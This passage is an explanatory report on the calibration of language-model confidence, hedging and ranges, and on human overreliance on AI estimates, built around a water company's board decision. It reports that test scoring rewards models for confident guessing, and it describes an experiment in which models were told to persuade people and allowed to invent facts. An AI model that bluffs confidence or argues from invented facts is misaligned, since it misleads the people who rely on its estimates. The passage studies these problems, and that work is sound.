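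In their last study, Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed advice equally often whether it gave a 75% range or a 95% range. For one question, the 75% range was 50 to 62 and the 95% range was 46 to 66. Both ranges correctly described the same uncertainty, so the study does not show whether readers would object to a range that is too narrow for its label, such as 50 to 62 labelled as 95%. Overconfident advisers make this kind of error.

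### Hedged answers from AI systems

A chat model can also express doubt in words. Some of the researchers behind the Theta experiment had earlier tested whether this helps, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some groups, the researchers added hedges to half of the answers, chosen at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

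First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", reduced people's agreement with the AI system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of their final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The system was no more accurate than a coin flip, which helps explain why people who never saw its answers scored 74.2%, slightly better than any group that did.

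Hedging could improve accuracy by making people rely less on every answer, which helps if the answers are often wrong but hurts if they are mostly right. It could also help people choose which answers to rely on, which is useful however good the system is. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues splits the results by whether the system was right, which lets readers distinguish these two effects.

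| Hedge and type of answer | Agreement without the hedge | Agreement with the hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person, right answers | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First person, wrong answers | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal, right answers | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal, wrong answers | 67.2% | 52.0% |

With first-person hedges, agreement fell by 3 points on right answers and by 8.4 points on wrong ones, so people became somewhat more selective. The hedges were random, so they can't have shown people which answers were wrong. More likely, they led some people to look for other evidence. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge, against 23% of those without one. With impersonal hedges, agreement fell by 11.7 points on right answers and 15.2 points on wrong ones, which looks more like a general drop in reliance.

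Random hedging would be less useful in a more accurate system. Suppose the first-person figures carried over to a system that was right 90% of the time. For every 100 hedged answers, readers would reject about 2.7 more right answers and avoid about 0.8 wrong ones, so they would be worse off. This is a rough calculation from exploratory figures, and Kim and colleagues found no loss on right answers when they compared the hedged groups with the group that saw no hedges. Still, telling a system that is usually right to hedge everything is a poor way to improve it.

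Hedges are more useful when they reflect how likely the model is to be right. In the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people decide which answers to rely on without needing to search for other evidence.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

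The 2024 models in the study hedged much more in Japanese than in English when the researchers prompted them to express their certainty. The extra hedging may not make Japanese readers safer, because the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. This is probably because hedges are so common in ordinary Japanese that readers don't take them as a strong sign of doubt. A risk report translated from English into Japanese may therefore convey less caution than the original, even if the translation keeps every "I think".

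Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on strongly worded answers that were wrong. They multiplied the rate of reliance by the share of such answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The shares of wrong answers come from old models, and the method assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment measured how wording changes overall reliance, but it could not test that assumption because participants never saw the answers.

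Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, which carry no marker of certainty, than on strongly confident ones. "Replacement would cost £4.37 million" is a plain statement. If the chat model had written "I'm not sure, but perhaps £4.37 million", the board would probably have given the figure less weight. The hedge would help if the model hedged its worse estimates more often than its better ones, or if it led somebody to ask for the quotations. Otherwise it would only make the board more hesitant about a figure that might be sound.

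## Can a model's stated confidence be believed?

Language models hedge their wrong answers more often than their right ones, but the difference is too small to make a hedge a reliable warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false answers from language models, found that the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. About three-quarters of the wrong answers therefore carried no hedge. Using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUC of 0.56, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

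The models also rarely flagged incomplete questions. When a prompt left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and 52% of the answers were wrong. A manager who asks what an old pumping station would cost to replace, without giving its capacity, is asking this kind of question, and the £4.37 million estimate may be a fair price for a station of a different size.

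### Four kinds of confidence

Hedges are one of four things that people call a model's confidence. The most basic is the probability that the model assigns to words. A language model writes by calculating how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next, and then picking one. The internal confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues came from these probabilities. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial services often hide them. The probabilities also depend on phrasing. If "£4.4 million" and "about £4.4 million" are equally likely, each gets only part of the probability, although they mean nearly the same thing.

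A stated percentage is easier to get than the probabilities a model assigns to its words, because the user can ask for one with the answer or in a follow-up message. The model generates this percentage as text, so it may not match those probabilities.

A model can hedge in its prose without being asked, but its hedges depend heavily on instructions. Tao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, including GPT-5, hedged unreliably when the prompt simply asked the question. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped, raising the AUC from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-5-mini on one set of factual questions.

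The fourth kind is the spread of a model's answers when a user asks the same question several times in separate conversations. A narrow spread can be falsely reassuring because the answers may share an error. For example, five estimates of a replacement cost could all fall between £4.3 million and £4.5 million and all be too low because they use the same outdated price per square metre.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of confidence for two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash: the percentage a model stated with its answer, and how well that answer agreed with three further answers. On 99 trivia questions, the stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUCs of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek. Agreement did worse, at 0.79 and 0.77, because the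 models often repeated their mistakes. In six of the two models' 17 errors, all three further answers repeated the error.

Older and smaller models gave the opposite result. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 family in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Agreement among ten answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two experiments also differed in the number of repeats and the difficulty of the questions, and 17 errors are too few to be conclusive. Still, it is probably worth asking a current model for a percentage on a factual question.

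A more accurate model can give less reliable confidence percentages. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than a much smaller model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

### How the request changes the reported confidence

A model can report quite different confidence in the same answer, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text around it. They tested five small open models, which anyone can download, on four sets of questions. When the answer followed the bare question, its words had an average probability of 0.149. When the same answer followed a prompt asking for a best guess and a probability, the average was 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this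 change reversed whether the word probabilities or the stated percentage was better calibrated.

Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. Writing a correct answer in its standard form, instead of an equally correct alternative, raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 6 points. The models also rated their own wrong answers 4 points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

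Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three ways, as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated. When the models could pass, a right answer scored one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored nothing, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models had given 13,121 of 15,000 answers a confidence of 90 or more, yet they passed on 26.8% of those, which is inconsistent with the confidence they had stated.

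Current models' confidence scores are steadier, but they still depend on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded it, the scores for the same answers changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If the water company sent every estimate with a score below 80% to an engineer, the wording of the prompt would affect whether the engineer saw some of them. DeepSeek Flash was right on 91% of the questions, but its average confidence was only 78% when it was asked in a follow-up message whether the answer was true.

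The tone of a prompt also affects stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the model's word probabilities. An instruction to make the two match had no significant effect. A more promising method in *BAS* (2026) is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which substantially reduced overconfidence. A company should keep to one wording, because a record of how often "90%" proved right under one prompt may not apply to another.

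### Why training can reward a confident guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident errors through the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

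A model can make such errors and still have sensible word probabilities. OpenAI's data for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred answers.

The rest of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

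They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. With a 95% chance of being right, it would score 0.5 on average by answering.

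The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from it. Developers can reward honesty in training regardless of what public tests measure, and some have started to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on hard factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but the newer one was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for the older one. OpenAI has also tried "confessions", described in eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*. The model writes a separate report on what it was uncertain about, and the report is graded only on its honesty.

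Tests have also changed. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs one that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon did not get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and mostly declined or partly answered the rest.

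A model can reasonably decline to answer a question about an obscure birthday, but declining is less useful when a manager asks for a replacement cost that nobody knows yet. The manager needs a range wide enough to be likely to include the actual cost, and a model that has learned to say when it doesn't know a fact may still give ranges that are too narrow.

### How often ranges contain the truth

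In FermiEval, a test by Epstein and colleagues, ranges labelled 99% contained the truth about 65% of the time. The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to answer 500 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, with ranges in whole powers of ten. Asking for more confidence made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the listed answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

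Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each attempt a model draws on only some of the plausible answers, as if there were no others. If those answers hold 65% of the probability, a range that covers them all will still contain the truth only 65% of the time. This hypothesis would explain why coverage stayed flat. GPT-4o-mini's word probabilities reflected more of the uncertainty. Ranges that the researchers built from its probabilities for each power of ten contained the truth 85 to 90% of the time.

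Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny takes up about 3.6 square centimetres, so the number is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. Such errors would make the models look worse than they are, but they don't fully explain the flat coverage, since much wider ranges would have included many of these answers too.

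Larger models from 2026 do better. Qin and Andriushchenko asked them for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, and let them search older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often, 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Three other tests from 2026 cover different subjects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* used the results of economics studies, *Predictive Credit* used machine-learning experiments, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used statistics on topics such as personality and health.

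| Test | Confidence requested | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | 80% | 65.3 to 82.9% |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 45.8 to 53.5% |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 44% at most |

Current ranges are therefore usually too narrow. In the economics test, however, the ranges from five of the six models contained the result about as often as intended, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so the width was a useful sign of how far off an estimate might be. This may be because effects in economics studies mostly fall within a span that a model can learn from earlier papers. In the machine-learning test, more information about an experiment widened the ranges, but they did not contain the result more often, so good coverage on one subject is weak evidence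 of good coverage on another.

Qin and Andriushchenko's results also suggest that it helps to specify a confidence level in the prompt. Without one, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. The models they tested at several levels widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not by enough. The small models in FermiEval did not widen theirs. More reasoning helped some models and not others.

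Coverage was worst for large numbers, falling below 65% for most models when the true value was above 100,000. The station's cost in pounds would be in that range. The test doesn't show whether asking for the answer in millions would help. Newer models mostly had better coverage than their predecessors from the same company, so the flagship models of autumn 2026 may come closer to 90%.

### Widening a range by past misses

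The water company can correct a range that is too narrow if it has records of earlier ones. Conformal adjustment is a statistical method that widens a range by the size of past misses. It needs a set of finished projects for which the same model, given the same prompt, produced a range. Suppose the company has 19 and wants 90% coverage:

1. For each project, measure how far the final cost fell outside the range. If the range was £2.0 to £2.4 million and the project cost £2.9 million, the miss is £0.5 million. If the cost fell inside the range, the miss is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end.
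2. Sort the 19 misses from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 0.9 by the number of projects plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so take the 18th smallest miss.
4. Subtract that miss from the bottom of the new range and add it to the top.

If the 18th smallest miss is £0.9 million, the station's range widens from £4.1–£4.8 million to £3.2–£5.7 million. A board with a budget ceiling of £5 million would have seen no problem with the first range, but the second shows that the project could go well over budget.

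The method works if the new project is like the past ones, because its miss is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when it is ranked with the 19 old misses. That gives a 90% chance (18 in 20) that the new miss is no larger than the 18th smallest old one, in which case the widened range contains the final cost. With fewer than nine past projects, the method can't give a 90% range, because the miss needed in step 3 would be beyond the end of the list.

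Epstein and colleagues found that this adjustment brought the coverage of the 99% ranges in FermiEval to almost exactly 99%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, ranges typically had to become two to five times wider. A company whose projects vary greatly in size should measure misses as percentages, because an error of £0.9 million is far more serious on a small pump house than on a treatment works.

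This assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, with no reason in advance to expect a larger or smaller miss. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It fails if the 19 projects date from before a jump in construction prices, or if they stood on firm ground and the new station will stand on a flood plain. It can also fail if the company has switched to a new model or reworded the prompt. The adjusted range will then probably contain the truth less than 90% of the time, and the calculation won't show that anything is wrong.

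*OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different hardware, aimed for 80% coverage. When its developers calculated the adjustment from randomly chosen past records, coverage on unfamiliar kinds of workload was only 64 to 69%. It reached 80% when they held back whole groups of similar workloads and measured the misses on those. Even the second method failed for cases beyond the limits of the past data, so the tool marks them as low confidence however narrow the predicted range is. The water company could likewise check whether the new station is larger, deeper or on worse ground than anything in its records.

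Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all projects. Coverage could be 98% for routine jobs and 70% for difficult ones. The past misses must also come from predictions made before the final costs were known. If the company runs a current model on old projects, the final costs may be in its training text or in the attached files, which would make the misses look too small.

Conformal adjustment of this kind widens a range, so it can't correct a single probability like the 2% chance of failure. Correcting that figure requires a record of past probabilities and their outcomes, and the model's own certainty is a poor substitute for one. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for event forecasts, a small model trained on past outcomes and human forecasts predicted errors more reliably than stated confidence did.

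## When does relying on an estimate become overreliance?

The water company's board could ignore the 2% figure, treat it as one opinion among several, or base its decision on it alone. Reliance is how far a person's decision or estimate moves towards the advice they receive. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A director can distrust a chat model and still use its figure because there is no time to find another before the meeting.

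Ibrahim and colleagues explain that researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong. This definition works in an experiment, where the researchers know the answers, but a board can't use it because it has to decide before anybody knows the answer. The definition also counts every error by a good source as a mistake by its users. It is more useful to say that people overrely on an estimate when they give it more weight than a reasonable person would on the same information, and underrely when they give it less. That information includes whatever the board could easily have looked up, so a director can't excuse a decision by saying that nobody asked for it.

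### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a forecasting system has given stations a 2% chance of failure 5,000 times, and 100 of those stations failed. The company relies on the system's 2% estimate for this station, waits, and loses £40 million when the station fails. It did not overrely on the estimate, because the system's record supported it and waiting was cheaper on average at that risk. About one in fifty such decisions will end in a failure, and nobody can know in advance which ones.

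Relying on a respected source becomes overreliance when a company ignores the source's later misses. If the system forecasts a 2% chance of failure in each of its next 200 cases and 12 of them fail, the recent failure rate is 6%, and a company that still acts on the 2% figure is overrelying.

A board can also accept an accurate estimate for a bad reason. Suppose it approves £4.37 million because the supporting paragraph reads well, and the final bill is £4.4 million. If the figure came from a chat model with no track record on such projects, the board overrelied and was lucky, since it would have approved £3.1 million if the paragraph had given that figure instead. If it instead came from a system with a strong track record that no director had checked, the board gave it about the right weight without knowing why. The board didn't overrely in this second case, but judging estimates by how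 well they are written will lead it to overrely when the next well-written figure comes from a worse source.

Now suppose the chief engineer raises the system's 2% estimate to 10% because the station is old. The system already took the station's age into account, and it has a better record than the engineer. Raising the estimate is therefore underreliance, even if the station fails that winter. The change could be justified if the engineer had seen a crack in a pump casing the week before, because the system had no data on the crack. New information can justify overruling a better forecaster in a way that a feeling that the number is too low can't.

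People do underrely in this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI helping them had been right about 76% of the time. The participants solved 37% of the puzzles on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. Copying every answer should have given them about 76%. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch.

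### Measuring how far people move

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the finance director expects a new station to cost £3 million, sees the chat model's estimate of £4.37 million and settles on £4.1 million. The director has moved £1.1 million of the £1.37 million between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.80.

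Whether 0.80 is too much depends on how accurate the director and the model have been. A model of advice-taking in Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, provides a benchmark. In it, people weight each source by how precise they believe it to be. Replacing those beliefs with the errors that past records support gives the weight a reasonable person would use:

warranted weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (advice's error)²]

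"Error" here means the typical size of past misses (strictly, their standard deviation). If the director's guesses are typically off by £600,000 and the model's by £300,000, the warranted weight on the model's estimate is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80, which is what the director gave it. If the model is typically off by £1.2 million, the warranted weight is 0.20, and the director should have moved to about £3.27 million. The formula assumes that neither source is systematically too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. That would not hold if both used the same outdated price list.

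So the weight of advice can't by itself show overreliance or why somebody changed their estimate. The director may have gone to £4.1 million after ringing a contractor. The measure also needs a first estimate, which organisations seldom record, and it can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice.

An experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri showed a further problem with averages. As part of a university course, 69 participants played an online game in which they acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" assistant or a human expert.

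| Label on the advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Average weight of advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks highest on one measure and lowest on the other, although both are calculated from the same forecasts. The fitted weight depends more than the average weight on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, the average weight is 0.40 but the fitted weight is 0.79. The estimates were too uncertain to establish a ranking on either measure, and each label came with different forecasting tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels made any difference.

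When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they gave it a combined weight of 0.65 and their own forecast 0.35. Even this much reliance may have been too little. In one set of 69 such rounds, their final forecasts missed by 30.3 units on average. Averaging the two recommendations and ignoring the participants' own forecasts would have missed by 25.0. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so this result is not evidence about real AI systems.

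Weight of advice also leaves out people who never see the advice. In some rounds, participants had to type a code to get the personal AI's recommendation. They got it in about half of the rounds with a four-character code, but in only a fifth of those with a ten-character code and a shorter time limit. A company that measures only how far its staff adjust their estimates after reading a forecast would miss those who never opened it.

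### Learning which adviser deserves weight

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn how good a language model is from a series of conversations with it. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again.

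The adviser was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. The researchers then used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the model had after this history. Only some participants received feedback, which meant learning the right answer after each conversation.

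The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model's feedback always supported the wrong answer, and the table shows how often students switched to that answer.

| | After four conversations with a helpful model | After four conversations with an unhelpful model |
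| --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to discount the unhelpful model only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. A one-line hint giving the model's answer, shown to other students, was much less persuasive than a conversation.

The earlier experiments used a fifth question that participants were unsure about, and the model was far more persuasive. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded 95% of participants and the unhelpful one persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the helpful model persuaded 90% and the unhelpful one 89%.

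In the fourth experiment, everyone received feedback and some had a human adviser. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A good record considerably increased the model's influence but made little difference to the human advisers' influence.

The students who overrelied most in the third experiment, judged by outcome, were the 67% who followed a helpful model to a wrong answer. But they also had the best reason to trust it, because they had just seen it be right four times out of four, including twice when they had been confidently wrong themselves. The 21% who followed a model that had been wrong every time had no such reason. On a two-choice question, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can choose the other answer.

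The students who received no feedback are harder to judge. In the first two experiments, participants got only 49% of the questions right unaided. They could reasonably expect a chat model to know more physics than that, so starting with a good deal of trust was not in itself a mistake. Students also recognised some bad arguments. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not carry their doubts over to the fifth conversation.

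The researchers instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to invent facts, so these rates don't measure how often chat models mislead people in ordinary use. The importance of feedback is more likely to hold in ordinary use, and it fits what Sah and colleagues found with human advisers.

### Executives, radiologists and physicians

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles a boardroom decision, reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. The participants then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and improved their forecasts.

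One share's price over one month is weak evidence about accuracy, because a sharp rise in Nvidia's price would have made the optimists look like the better forecasters. The overconfidence is better evidence of overreliance, because a chat about a share price probably gives an executive little new information about the next month and so shouldn't make anyone much more confident. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and that executives deferred to its apparent authority. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show how well a forecasting system with a scored record would have done.

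Doctors can check advice against the patient's scans and records, so they have less excuse for following a clear error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

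Ten right answers in a row justify some confidence in a source. But the radiologists also had the image, and the experienced ones could see more in it, so the same suggestion deserved less weight from them than from novices. Similarly, a chief engineer with the maintenance log open should give the chat model's 2% estimate less weight than a finance director who can't read the log should.

Qazi and his colleagues ran a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (protocol in Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*; trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*). All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the suggestions. One group had access to sound suggestions, while the other group's contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Despite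 the training, the second group scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of the six cases. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and shown a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on ratings by three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the suggestions alone, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

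Both trials show what can happen when AI advice is wrong, but because the researchers planted the errors, neither shows whether physicians do better overall with AI or without it. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested this with unaltered answers. Access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher. Those physicians probably gave the model's answers too little weight.

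### When human judgement lowers accuracy

An investment contest produced a similar result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training to predict which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries while fundraising was still open, so nobody could look up the results.

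The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Gemini placed 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%. When the researchers merged these two rankings, the score was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

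Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's and the investor's rankings afterwards by a fixed rule, so the investor never read Gemini's reasons or chose when to object. They could identify the best model and the best investor only after seeing the results, although models that did well tended to do well again on a second set of 26 ventures. With 30 ventures, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

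The ranking score may also not measure what an investor cares about. The managers ranked the ventures badly overall but were good at spotting the biggest successes. Their top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks.

For other organisations, the most important condition in this study is that the people in the contest had no information beyond what the models had. The study therefore supports leaving a better forecaster's ranking unchanged when everyone has the same information. It does not apply to someone with extra information, such as an engineer who has seen a cracked casing.

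*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that AI agents found and analysed. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

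The gain of 0.53 is the relevant figure for a company whose only alternative is its own unaided staff. If the company could also let the AI system decide alone, and knows in advance whether the staff or the AI is better, the relevant figure is the shortfall of 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, which covered many tasks besides forecasting. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a job, though Vaccaro and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

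Simple arithmetic explains how the same reviewers can improve one system and spoil another. If an AI system gives the right answer a share *a* of the time, and reviewers keep a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, then:

accuracy after review = a × k + (1 − a) × c

In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues measured how often people kept an AI system's right answers and how often they corrected its wrong ones. They used logic questions from the American law school admission test, chosen so that the system was right 60% of the time. Participants who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 kept 89.2% of the system's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, well above the system's 60%.

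If they had applied the same review to a system that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been 85%, and they would have done better to accept every answer. Reviewing the answers and accepting them all would be equally accurate if the system were right about 81% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because people might overrule a better system less often, and its errors might be harder to spot.

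The weight the board gives to the answer's estimate can decide whether the company should replace the pumping station early. Suppose 4% of the company's stations of this age fail each year, and the board's final estimate is a weighted average of that 4% and the 2% in the answer. If the 2% comes from a system with a long record and deserves a weight of 0.8, the final estimate is 2.4%, just below the 2.5% at which early replacement pays, and the company should wait. If it comes from a chat model with no record on pumping stations and deserves a weight of 0.2, the final estimate is 3.6%, and the company should replace the station now. To justify waiting, the board needs grounds for giving the 2% a weight of more than 0.75.

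## How doubt disappears as an estimate moves through an organisation

The board needs to know where the 2% came from to decide how much weight it deserves, but that information is often lost before a figure reaches a board. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, use the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Recipients can't judge whether the conclusion is sound, so they have to decide how far to trust the sender.

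Organisations couldn't work unless people passed conclusions upward without all the evidence behind them. A board doesn't have time to read every maintenance log, and an engineer who has read the logs can usually interpret them better than the directors could. But the directors are then relying on somebody having examined the evidence, and when a figure comes from a chat model, it's possible that nobody has.

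### From chat answer to board paper

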